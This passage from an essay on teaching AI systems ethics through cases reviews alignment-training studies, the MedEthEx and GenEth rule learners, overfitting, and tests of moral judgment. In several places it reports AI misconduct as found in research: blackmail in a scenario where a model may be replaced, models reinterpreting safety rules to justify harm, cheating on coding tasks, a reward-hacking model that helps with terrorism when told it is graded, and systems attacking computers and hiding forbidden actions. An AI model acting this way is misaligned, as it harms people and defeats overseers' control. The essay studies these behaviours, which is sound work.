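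Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the documents' source text. All had the same five rules. The first had only these, the second also explained the reasons for each rule, and the third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. This supports the finding about reasons in *Teaching Claude Why*, but the two projects are not fully independent, since Kutasov also advised Li and colleagues.

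### A negative result from OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had less success with training on documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment on three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers and users intend, and midtraining is training between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that make good choices in fictional scenarios, a second on documents about systems that make bad choices, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

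On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, models trained on the good-AI documents scored best and those trained on the bad-AI documents scored worst, as expected. The harmful effect of the bad-AI documents tended to disappear during reasoning training. On seven broader chat tests, the two sets of documents mostly led to similar scores, and both did at least as well as no documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on the bad-AI documents scored higher than the one trained on the good-AI documents. When the models acted as agents, for instance on coding problems that they could solve only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly.

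The researchers have no firm explanation, but they suggest that exposure to text about misbehaviour of any kind may make a model more sensitive to the topic, which later training can build on.

At first sight this contradicts the two Anthropic projects, but the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen models with 32 billion parameters | Small Claude model | Model about the size of o4-mini |
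| Documents | Discuss the model's intended principles and the reasons for them | Discuss Claude's constitution | Show fictional AIs choosing well or badly |
| Training afterwards | Conversations that follow the principles | General examples, some with extra examples of good conduct, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training |
| Main tests | Email agent that may be replaced | Temptation tests, questions about the constitution and an audit | Multiple choice, varied chats and agents |
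| Effect of documents | Large when combined with conversations | Improvement that lasted through reinforcement learning | Clear only close to the documents |

The most important difference is probably the training that came after the documents. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, but Li and colleagues found that documents work best together with examples of good conduct, which OpenAI's models did not get. The documents also differ. OpenAI lists teaching a model its intended principles among the variants it has not tried. Quantity is a less likely explanation, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, while 41 million were enough in Li and colleagues' scaling experiments.

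All three projects used a version of the blackmail scenario, their most similar test. In OpenAI's version, the model that had read about good AI did behave better than the one that had read about bad AI, which agrees with the other two projects' results.

It is unclear whether the benefit would survive reasoning training. Kutasov and colleagues showed that it survives reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but that encourages similar behaviour to training on the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, which have little to do with ethics. Li and colleagues suspect that their own method might not help much after large amounts of reasoning training. Settling the question would require training a model on the Anthropic documents and conversations, then giving it OpenAI's reasoning training.

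### Training for a chosen theory

The documents and examples above mix several kinds of moral consideration. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried to train a model to follow one ethical theory at a time. They began with 680 scenarios on which human judges had disagreed. In one, the reader is in a war zone with a wounded enemy who cannot fight now but soon will. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and chose an option each time. In the war-zone scenario, it chose to kill the enemy only when reasoning as a utilitarian.

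An and Du kept the 171 scenarios on which the three theories did not all agree. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, for each theory, using reinforcement learning on 119 of the scenarios, and tested it on another 50. The model earned 3 points for choosing the theory's option, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It could also earn up to 2 points for using words associated with the theory.

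They measured success by a score that compares the theories with each other:

S(f) = exp(s(f)/τ) / Σ exp(s(g)/τ)

Here s(f) is roughly the share of scenarios in which the model chooses the option that theory f favours. The sum runs over all three theories g, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the score exaggerates differences. The utilitarian copy rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological copy from 0.207 to 0.657, but the virtue copy fell from 0.586.

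A score of 0.964 does not mean the model made the utilitarian choice 96% of the time. With τ = 0.1, for instance, a model that agreed with utilitarianism in 70% of scenarios and with each of the other theories in 40% would score about 0.91. An and Du also reported each copy's best score on the test scenarios during training. This makes the deontological copy in particular look better, because its score peaked halfway through and then declined.

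Still, the utilitarian result is a substantial shift from only 119 training scenarios, and the test prompts did not mention any theory, so the model evidently learned something that applies beyond its training cases. But the verdicts came from Claude rather than a philosopher, so the model learned Claude's idea of a utilitarian. The test scenarios also came from the same collection as the training ones, so the result is little evidence of how the model would handle a real patient who refuses treatment.

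### How far good conduct spreads

A larger OpenAI project had more encouraging results from rewarding good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good answer. In one, about a medical study that the assistant could not verify, a good answer had to retract the assistant's earlier claim and avoid inventing citations.

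The new model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independently built tests. The average gain was about nine percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores on three tests got significantly worse. In another experiment, all the new conversations were about health, but the model also improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests for deception and for cheating on coding tasks.

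This generalisation from one field to others is the kind that casuistic ethics needs. It also fits with the negative midtraining result from the same company. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the model for its own conduct in difficult situations, whereas the midtrained models were only trained on text about the conduct of fictional AIs.

Lessons do not always spread so far. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but still refused ordinary users who asked for help with terrorism. It would help with these requests if the prompt said that it was being graded. The training had changed how the model behaved in one kind of situation, and a few words in the prompt could make a different request look like that situation.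 Good lessons can presumably stay confined in the same way.

Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside models. In the team's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also wrote that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

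His assessment is based on the team's experience rather than any single experiment. It does not contradict the main results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that training on narrow examples fails to generalise. They are more hopeful about varied examples that include good reasons. But their evidence comes mostly from tests and audits, while Lindsey's team also has to investigate what models do in real use.

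## How a learner draws too little or too much from its cases

Cointe and colleagues wrote that nobody can guarantee a casuistic agent's behaviour because of under-learning and over-learning, but they did not say how to recognise either fault. MedEthEx's data set is a good place to look for both, because it has only 18 possible patients and anyone can check a rule against all of them.

Let T(r) be the share of training cases that a rule r gets wrong, and U(r) the share of unseen cases that it gets wrong. A rule under-learns if it makes errors in training that a more detailed rule would avoid. A rule r over-learns if there is another rule s such that

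T(r) < T(s) but U(r) > U(s)

In other words, r fits the examples better than s does, but s is the better guide to new cases.

### Four learners and 18 patients

The table compares four ways of using MedEthEx's training cases. Anderson and colleagues published a score only for the last one, and the other three scores are new calculations. A verdict counts as correct if their project's ethicist accepts it.

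| Learner | Training cases correct (of 4) | Unseen cases correct (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise the four cases and accept every other refusal | 4 | 9 |
| Copy the verdict of the nearest case, with all features counting equally | 4 | 9 |
| Accept only fully autonomous refusals | 3 | 13 |
| Apply MedEthEx's four clauses | 4 | 14 |

The memoriser has learned nothing about patients outside its memory. It gets nine of those 14 right only because it accepts by default, and accepting is the correct answer for 11 of the 18 patients. If it tried again by default, it would get only five of the 14 right, and its training score would still be perfect. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show how well the memoriser or the nearest-neighbour method handles new patients.

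The crude rule gets a training case wrong but does much better on new patients. Autonomy alone gives the correct verdict for 16 of the 18 patients. In the two exceptions, the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, but no preventable harm and little or no benefit is at stake. The man who believed false rumours about a drug is one of these exceptions and also one of only four training cases, so the rule looks worse in training than it is.

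By the definitions above, the crude rule under-learns, because MedEthEx's clauses do better on both the training cases and new ones. The memoriser over-learns, because it does better than the crude rule on the training cases but worse on new ones. A designer who looked only at training scores would reject the crude rule but could not tell the memoriser from MedEthEx.

Several rules can also fit a learner's cases equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. The four training verdicts leave 14 patients undecided, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to decide them. Most are absurd, and only three remain if more harm or benefit at stake never counts in favour of accepting the patient's refusal. These three differ only over the two patients MedEthEx had to guess about. Treatment would prevent some harm to one and severe harm to the other, without improving either's quality of life. The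 doctor could try again to persuade both, only the one facing severe harm, or neither.

Anderson and colleagues explain that their program, MedEthEx, tends to limit as few duties as possible in each clause, and that other sets of clauses would also cover the positive cases. This differs from over-learning because the three rules have the same training score and there is no evidence yet for choosing between them.

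### What one wrong verdict does

So far every training verdict has been correct. Suppose someone wrongly records "try again" as the verdict for the man who believed the rumours, the only training case that could have revealed the crude rule's weakness. The rule now fits all four training cases, but it is still wrong about the same two of the 18 patients.

The memoriser repeats the mistake but adds no others, so its errors rise from five in 18 to six. The nearest-neighbour method's errors rise from five to nine, because it also applies this man's verdict to three other patients. Two of those three made fully autonomous refusals with no harm at stake. MedEthEx has to cover every positive example, so it would have to learn the mistake too. Any rule that fits the four recorded verdicts, and never treats extra harm or benefit as a reason to accept, makes between one and three errors.

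Mislabelling the case of the man who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons would do more damage. His is the only fully autonomous refusal in the training set, so the verdicts on nine patients depend on it. If his case were labelled "try again", the rule "try again if there is any preventable harm or a large benefit to lose" would fit all four training cases, even though it ignores autonomy. That rule gives the wrong verdict on seven of the 18 patients.

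Small training sets are efficient because the learner uses each case to decide many others, but this also means that one wrong verdict can lead to many wrong decisions. Getting a second opinion on each of the four verdicts would take little effort compared with the harm that one error could do.

### A driver who swerves

GenEth's rule for assisted driving makes no errors on its six training cases, all presumably judged correctly. But it gives a poor answer to a fairly ordinary case that Anderson and Anderson did not include. A pedestrian steps into the road, too close for the car to stop, and the driver swerves into an empty lane. If the car took over, it would steer back into its own lane and hit the pedestrian. The scores below are new but follow the pattern of the training cases.

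| Duty | Car takes over | Driver stays in control | Takeover minus driver | Driver minus takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a collision with an object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Keep within the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The rule gives contradictory rankings of taking over and leaving the driver in control. Its first clause ranks an action higher if it is better by at least 1 at staying in lane. Taking over is better by 2, so the car should take over. The third clause ranks an action higher if it is better by at least 1 at preventing harm. Leaving the driver in control is better by 2, so the car should not take over.

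Anderson and Anderson treat two actions as equally preferable when each is at least as good as the other. The car therefore has no ethical reason to let the driver save the pedestrian, which is clearly the wrong result.

This happens because the two options differ in lane-keeping in only one training case, where the driver is drifting and nobody is in danger. That case fits "prefer staying in lane" and "prefer staying in lane unless it endangers someone" equally well. GenEth searches for the most general rule that excludes the negative cases, so it leaves out the condition about danger.

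Adding the swerving driver as a seventh case would fix this. The ethicist would say that the driver should stay in control, and GenEth would then have to revise the first clause so that it no longer favoured the takeover. It could do so by requiring a harm differential of at least −1, which the drifting driver would still satisfy. But the clause about collisions has no such limit. A driver who scrapes a parked car to avoid a child would produce the same contradiction, and fixing it would require an eighth case or a designer who noticed the similarity.

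A program could look for contradictions like these without an ethicist's help by going through possible sets of scores and listing those where each action ranks above the other. Someone would still have to decide which of them could happen on a real road and what the car should do in those cases.

### Overfitting in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers also draw general conclusions from verdicts on cases. Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* (2025) that they often do so by building models, which predict the moral verdict from a description of a situation. Unlike a moral law, a model can have exceptions, but it should predict well. Powers thinks that philosophers make their models less accurate when they add a special condition for every verdict that doesn't fit, and that their field has no accepted practice to prevent this.

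The main example is Kant, who held that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. This principle does not distinguish between men and women, so it seems to imply that unequal marriages are wrong. But people around Kant found such marriages unremarkable, and he himself wrote of the husband's superiority to the wife. Adding that claim to the principle makes it match the verdicts of his time, but also makes it permit unequal incomes and an unequal public life, which worsens its predictions about other cases. Powers does not suggest that Kant reasoned this way.

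Powers sees the same risk in the literature on runaway trolleys, where a bystander can save five people by diverting a trolley toward one. The index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm lists 25 trolley cases, many of them with variations. In one case, a tractor is also heading for the five, and the body of the person hit by the diverted trolley would stop the tractor. A philosopher who revises a theory to fit the tractor case may make it worse at handling ordinary choices between harming one person and letting several die.

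The advice is sensible but harder to apply than it looks. In MedEthEx's data, the man who believed the rumours is the only exception to the rule "accept only fully autonomous refusals". Someone suspicious of exceptions might discard the verdict on him and adopt that rule, which gets two patients in 18 wrong. If an expert had judged him wrongly, his case would have fitted the rule and the mistake would not have stood out. An exception may therefore be a sign of a bad verdict, but it may also be the most informative case in the set.

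*Why Health Is Not Special* (Hanson, 2002) gives a more exact argument for preferring simple principles. Hanson compares moral reasoning to fitting a curve through scattered points, where the points are people's intuitions about cases and the curve is a principle. One can judge a principle by multiplying how plausible it was beforehand by how likely the intuitions would be if it were true. The more often intuitions are wrong, the less a mismatch counts against a simple principle.

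MedEthEx's four cases are enough to put numbers on this. Suppose each expert verdict has an independent chance e of being wrong. The crude rule contradicts one verdict out of four, so its likelihood is e(1 − e)³. MedEthEx's clauses contradict none, so theirs is (1 − e)⁴. The ratio in favour of the clauses is

(1 − e)⁴ / [e(1 − e)³] = (1 − e) / e

Now suppose someone first thought the crude rule five times as plausible because it is simpler. If experts are wrong 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, so the clauses end up more plausible. If experts are wrong 20% of the time, the ratio is only 4, so the crude rule stays more plausible. The two are equally plausible at an error rate of one in six.

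More evidence can reverse this result. The crude rule's other error concerns a misinformed patient who refuses with nothing at stake. If an expert also said to accept that refusal, the ratio at 20% would be 4² = 16, and the evidence would again favour the clauses. But this assumes the two verdicts are independent. Hanson points out that errors about similar cases may be correlated, and a prejudice that affected both verdicts would make the second nearly worthless as evidence.

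Hanson thinks that intuitions about health care are especially unreliable. In his account, people evolved to care for sick allies largely to show loyalty, and are mostly unaware of this motive. He suggests that the urge to protect others from their own health choices has similar origins. If he is right, the verdicts most in doubt are those in favor of the doctor trying again. He recommends relying more on moral intuitions from other areas of life and applying the resulting principles to medicine. This "might, but need not" lead to a principle as simple as utilitarianism. In *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future*, Beckstead (2013) also argues for trusting intuitions less, and against rejecting a moral view because of a few counterexamples.

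The mathematical part of Hanson's argument is sound, but the part about health care is much less certain. He acknowledges that no account of how human health-care behaviour evolved is widely accepted. A preference for simplicity also doesn't determine which simple rule to choose. "Accept every refusal" is simpler than the crude rule and less paternalistic, but it matches the experts' verdicts on only 11 of the 18 patients. Hanson could reply that he doubts those verdicts, in which case they can't be used to test his view.

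Particularists object to comparing moral learning to fitting a curve to noisy data. If a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another, a departure from the pattern may be a correct response to a different situation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy compares moral experience to knowing the word "and". Someone who has learned only that it joins two statements will be puzzled by "the smoke rose higher and higher", which a competent speaker understands and accepts as correct usage.

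The case of the man who believed the rumours supports this objection, because it is a real exception to the crude rule. But the objection doesn't justify keeping every exception. If it did, the best account of the 18 patients would be a list of all 18 verdicts, which a memoriser with enough memory would produce. That list would give no verdict on a nineteenth patient. According to the encyclopedia's entry on both views, particularists and their opponents agree that a huge either/or statement like this is not a moral principle, partly because it contains irrelevant details and explains nothing.

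This exception differs from noise because there is a good reason for it. Anderson and colleagues accept the man's refusal because the drug could help him so little that changing his mind is not worth it. The same reason applies to a patient with nothing at stake, a case whose verdict the program had not been given. A recording error would have no such reason behind it, although someone determined to defend the error could probably invent one.

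### Remedies and their costs

More cases improve a learner's rule only if earlier cases haven't already settled them. Ten more fully autonomous refusals would add nothing to MedEthEx's rule, because the case of the religious patient already settles them, whereas a single case of a driver who swerves would improve GenEth's rule. Covering the variety of possible cases becomes harder as the number of features grows. With the ranges of scores in the six driving cases, the five duties allow 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 combinations of differentials. Many could never occur, but even a small fraction of the rest would be too many for a panel of ethicists to judge.

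Verdicts on unusual cases are also unreliable. Powers recommends giving priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. MedEthEx's 18 patient cases meet this standard well, since they all come from varying three scores in one dilemma. But a machine in use can't choose its cases. A car that faces two dangers at once has to do something, even though a philosopher may set the tractor case aside as too contrived to justify changing a theory.

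Preferring simpler rules takes none of the experts' time. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties between models that are equal in every other relevant respect, and the MedEthEx data support this. Of the three rules that remained after training, the simplest is to try again whenever a flawed refusal would lead to any preventable harm, and it matches the ethicist's verdicts. If simplicity could overrule a verdict, the learner would instead favour the crude rule, which makes two errors. Hanson's calculation allows for overruling verdicts when they are unreliable enough, but a designer would need to estimate the experts' error rate to use it, and can't do so from the four MedEthEx cases with one verdict each.

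A rule's simplicity also depends on how people describe the cases. If the experts used a single feature called "worth another conversation", the rule for all 18 patients would be one line long, but the complexity would be hidden in how they scored each patient on it.

Experts can also state their reasons. If the ethicist had said that the drifting driver should lose control only because nobody would get hurt, GenEth's designers would have known to limit the first clause. Reasons also helped in Anthropic's experiments with language models. But they take longer to collect than verdicts, and experts may not agree on them. A program that required a shared reason for each verdict would have lost much of what Toulmin's commissioners agreed on. An expert may also think up a reason only after reaching the verdict.

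The cheapest remedy for underdetermination is to ask about cases on which the remaining rules disagree:

1. List the rules that fit the verdicts so far.
2. Find a possible case to which they give different answers.
3. Ask the experts about it, and remove the rules that give the wrong answer.
4. Repeat until the remaining rules agree on every case that matters.

For MedEthEx, this takes one or two questions. The first could be about a patient who has been misled about a treatment that would prevent some harm but not improve her quality of life. If the experts would try again to change her mind, they should also try again when the harm is severe, so only one of the three rules remains. If they would accept her decision, their answer to a second question, about severe harm, rules out one of the other two. GenEth's help system already suggests what type of case might refine its rule further,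 but the ethicist still has to supply the case.

This procedure can only choose among the rules on the list. If every candidate ignores pressure from the patient's family, they will all give the same verdict on a patient whose son answers for her, and nobody will ask the experts about her. A wrong verdict at the start can also remove the correct rule for good. In the example with the mislabelled patient, further questions would only narrow down the rules that fit the mistake. To catch this, the designers would have to put some of the old cases to experts again, preferably ones who have not seen the first answers.

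## Testing on unseen cases

Anderson and Anderson used what they call the Ethical Turing Test to test the rules that GenEth had learned. In Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In the Andersons' version, the machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's. They do not say what number would be significant.

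The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) agreed with the system's. Each ethicist agreed with it on between 75% and 100% of the questions. On every question, at least three of the five agreed with it.

These figures overstate GenEth's performance. Seventeen of the 28 questions were cases GenEth had trained on, so its rules were bound to reproduce the verdicts it had learned. The ethicist who agreed with the system every time was the one who worked on the project. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

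The system's majority support on every question also depends on the project's ethicist. All five ethicists agreed with the system on 17 questions. The other 11 drew 17 dissenting answers, with at most two on each, so five questions had one dissenter and six had two. Since the project's ethicist never dissented, the four outside ethicists must have been evenly split on those six.

But the outside ethicists often disagreed with each other too. Assuming each question had two possible answers, two of them gave the same answer 77% of the time on average, less often than they agreed with GenEth. By that standard, GenEth did about as well as anyone could expect.

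Anderson and Anderson think that rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer would improve the result. It probably would, but it would also make the test easier than real use, where a car has to identify which features are present without that help.

### What 11 cases can show

Only the 11 questions that GenEth had not trained on can show how its rules handle new cases. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer on a share p of the cases it meets in use, and count an answer as wrong if most ethicists reject it. If the test cases are independent, the chance of getting n of them right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible after n cases without an error, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which

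(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 11 cases, p is about 0.24, so a rule that misjudges almost a quarter of new cases would still get all 11 right about one time in 20.

| Test cases, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Surgeons have the same problem when an operation has not yet gone badly wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut for more than 30 cases: divide 3 by the number of cases to estimate how high the risk could be. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

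Showing that a rule's error rate is below 1% therefore takes 299 cases without an error. If five ethicists judge each case, they must give 1,495 verdicts, over ten times as many as the Andersons collected. If the rule makes one error, the number of cases required rises to 473.

MedEthEx does not need this calculation because its three scores can describe only 18 different cases, and its rule matches the project's ethicist on all of them. But this agreement doesn't show how well the rule works for a patient whose case the scores describe badly.

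The formula also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of those the system will meet in use, but the Andersons chose theirs by hand. Both unseen driving questions were milder versions of training cases: a driver slightly over the speed limit, and a bale of hay in the road without another vehicle close behind. Neither resembles the driver who swerves to avoid a pedestrian, a case that GenEth's rule can't resolve. The error rate on real roads could therefore be above 24% even if the rule answered all 11 questions correctly.

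If the test cases are not a random sample, the results can sometimes be corrected. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests sorting them into classes, estimating how common each class is in use, and weighting the results accordingly. Suppose a hospital tests a program on 80 difficult refusals from its ethics committee and 20 routine ones. The program gets 16 of the difficult cases and one of the routine ones wrong, an error rate of 17%. If only a tenth of the hospital's refusals are difficult, the estimate for actual use is

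0.1 × 16/80 + 0.9 × 1/20 = 6.5%

But most of this estimate now depends on just 20 routine cases. The program is also wrong about one difficult patient in five, which the average doesn't show, and mistakes may harm those patients the most.

Testers may also want to know whether they have found every kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a way to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. Testers update this limit as results come in and can stop once it is low enough. This method also assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases that arise in use.

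### A better test

A hospital that wanted to test a program for refusals of treatment could proceed as follows:

1. Set some judged cases aside before training, and keep them from everyone who works on the program.
2. Make pairs of cases that differ in one morally relevant feature, and check whether the verdict changes when it should.
3. Rewrite cases without changing anything morally relevant, and check that the verdict stays the same.
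4. Add cases that are very different from the training cases.
5. Have several experts judge every case independently, and compare the program's agreement with them to their agreement with one another.

The first step is easy to get wrong, because a test case becomes a training case as soon as a designer changes the program in response to it. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), which looks for the parts of language models that handle moral judgments, avoids a similar mistake. It selects those parts using one set of sentence pairs, warns that results on the same pairs are inflated, and tests the parts on new pairs. Language models may also have seen the answers to published test sets during training. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 evaluations of the ethical competence of language models, 66 of which used fixed sets of cases.

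The sentence pairs also illustrate the second step. In one pair, the model completes a sentence about lying to save innocent lives and another about lying to save one's public face. For refusals, a tester could change only whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous. MedEthEx's 18 patients form nine such pairs. The verdict should change in seven and stay the same in the two where little or nothing is at stake. The crude rule "accept only fully autonomous refusals" gets the first seven pairs right and the other two wrong, so a test needs pairs of both kinds.

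For the fourth step, the hospital could include a patient whose son answers every question for her, or one whose notes don't say whether she understands her illness. In the second case, a good program would ask whether she does. Only three of the evaluations in Snoswell and colleagues' review tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Almost all the evaluations in the review gave the model the morally relevant facts already picked out, and only one made it find them in a raw stream of information. Unfamiliar cases like the hospital's are useful because they can reveal failures that other tests miss, as when Anthropic audited Claude in situations far from its training and found misconduct that tests close to the training had missed.

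The fifth step provides a baseline, because nobody should expect a program to agree with experts more than they agree among themselves. But the program's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other must be measured in the same way. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 scenarios from ETHICS. Three leading models matched the majority 88% to 89% of the time, and pairs of people agreed 88% of the time. The models look as good as people only because these are different measures. With three judges and two possible answers, 88% agreement between pairs implies that each person matched the majority about 94% of the time, partly because their own vote counted toward it. Comparing the models with individual judges would be fairer.

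A hospital that uses someone else's answers should check those answers too. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that new participants who answered questions from published tests matched the official answers 88% of the time on simple ethical questions but only 72% of the time on moral permissibility. A model that scored 100% on the moral permissibility test would often disagree with ordinary people.

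### When the wording changes the verdict

The third step, rewriting cases, has proved a demanding test for language models. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts about personal conflicts from the Reddit community AmItheAsshole. They had another language model rewrite each post in 11 ways that were meant to leave the conflict unchanged. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that the conflict was unchanged in all of them.

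Four models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, then judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault. They could also decline to give a verdict. The models made 129,156 judgments of the rewritten posts. For a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the posts unchanged and varied how they asked for the verdict.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
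|---|---|
| None (the same question asked three times) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as mentioning the weather | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to sway the model | 10.8% |
| A different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, so the model answers freely | 55.0% |

Small edits changed verdicts about as often as asking the same question again. But retelling the story in the third person changed 27% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation first changed almost as many, even though doing so adds no information about the conflict. More than half of the verdict changes caused by rewriting also reversed whether the model blamed the narrator.

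In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four switched to blaming him.

The 55% figure probably overstates the problem. Without instructions, the models gave no clear verdict on about a fifth of the posts, which may be a sensible response to a stranger's quarrel. Another model sorted the free answers into the five categories, and two people who sorted a sample of them agreed on only 66%. Changing who tells the story can also suggest different intentions. But these problems don't explain why moving the same instructions to another place changed more than a fifth of the verdicts.

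Rewriting a post changed the verdict mostly in ambiguous cases. When a model first blamed nobody, rewriting changed its verdict 54% of the time, compared with 9% when it first blamed the other person. Rewriting also changed verdicts more often for posts that a model judged inconsistently when asked repeatedly. A hospital could therefore ask its program about each patient several times, in different words, and pass the case to a person if the answers differ.

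Rewording a case can't directly affect MedEthEx, because its rule receives only scores. But it can affect the doctor who enters the answers, for instance if the patient's account suggests she understands her illness and her daughter's suggests she doesn't. A fair test of MedEthEx would therefore include the doctors.

### More consistent but less accurate

A program can also be consistent but wrong. A program that accepts every patient's refusal gives the same verdict however the case is worded, but it gives the right verdict for only 11 of MedEthEx's 18 patients.

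Training can push a language model in this direction. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study published in October, tried to improve a small model's moral judgment by rewarding it for good arguments. The training had four main steps:

1. Take 156 dilemmas from classic novels, and use a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both of the conflicting duties.
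2. Have the model write eight arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism.
3. Have the same model compare the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and choose the better one.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make arguments like the winners more likely.

After training, the model was more decisive and used "must" and "should" more often. Reversing the order of the two options in ambiguous dilemmas changed its choice 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3% before training. A tester who looked only at this result would conclude that the model's moral judgment had improved.

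The model did worse on two other tests and about the same on a third. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It accepted a misleading framing of a problem in 7.5% of advice posts, up from 5.2%. When it was given the same conflict from each side in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will tend to accept the premises in the prompt, since that is the easiest way to reach one. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They used only one small model and ran each version of the training once, although two variants of the method showed the same pattern. The loss of accuracy is modest, and choosing the moral of a fable is very different from advising a patient. Still, the result shows that designers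 need to test consistency and accuracy separately.

### Conformity and correctness

Apart from the consistency checks, these tests mostly measure agreement with human judges, who can be wrong. If every ethicist on a panel gave too little weight to the wishes of elderly patients, a program that learned this prejudice would get a perfect score, and one that treated elderly patients better would score lower.

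Someone who uses experts as the standard can reply that the test is meant only to detect under-learning and over-learning. Both are failures to learn what the experts meant to teach, so agreement with the experts on unseen cases is the right way to detect them. Whether the experts are right is a separate question. This is a good defence of the test, but it means that a high score alone cannot show that a program behaves well.

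A second reply is that every alternative also relies on someone's judgment. A designer who tests the program against utilitarianism has had to choose utilitarianism. Snoswell and colleagues go further and argue that when reasonable people disagree, there may be no single correct answer to test against. They would check whether a verdict is reasonable, and only ten of the 69 evaluations did this. A panel could do so by marking every option it finds acceptable. Both answers might then pass on the six questions that divided the Andersons' outside ethicists.

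Testers can compare reasons as well as verdicts. Machidon and colleagues asked people and models which principles, such as harm or honesty, made an action wrong. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of principles in both, divided by the number in either. For everyday moral questions, the average overlap between a person and a model was 0.35. They conclude that agreement on verdicts can hide different moral reasons. But the overlap between two people was only 0.42, so most of the difference would remain if another person replaced the model.

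Experts can make mistakes about reasons too. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, 53 moral philosophy experts helped write lists of points that a good answer to each dilemma should cover. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) found that 44% of these lists broke the test's own rule about how general the points should be. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 percentage points on average, so part of what looked like poor moral reasoning came from how the experts had written the lists.

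Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, think that comparing behaviour is not enough. They would build systems that represent their norms explicitly, then verify how they make decisions. GenEth's rules allow such verification, but the designers of language models must rely more on tests. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends a behavioural test as a sufficient condition for an artificial intelligence to act morally. Even if such a test is sufficient, 11 questions would be a very small sample of behaviour.

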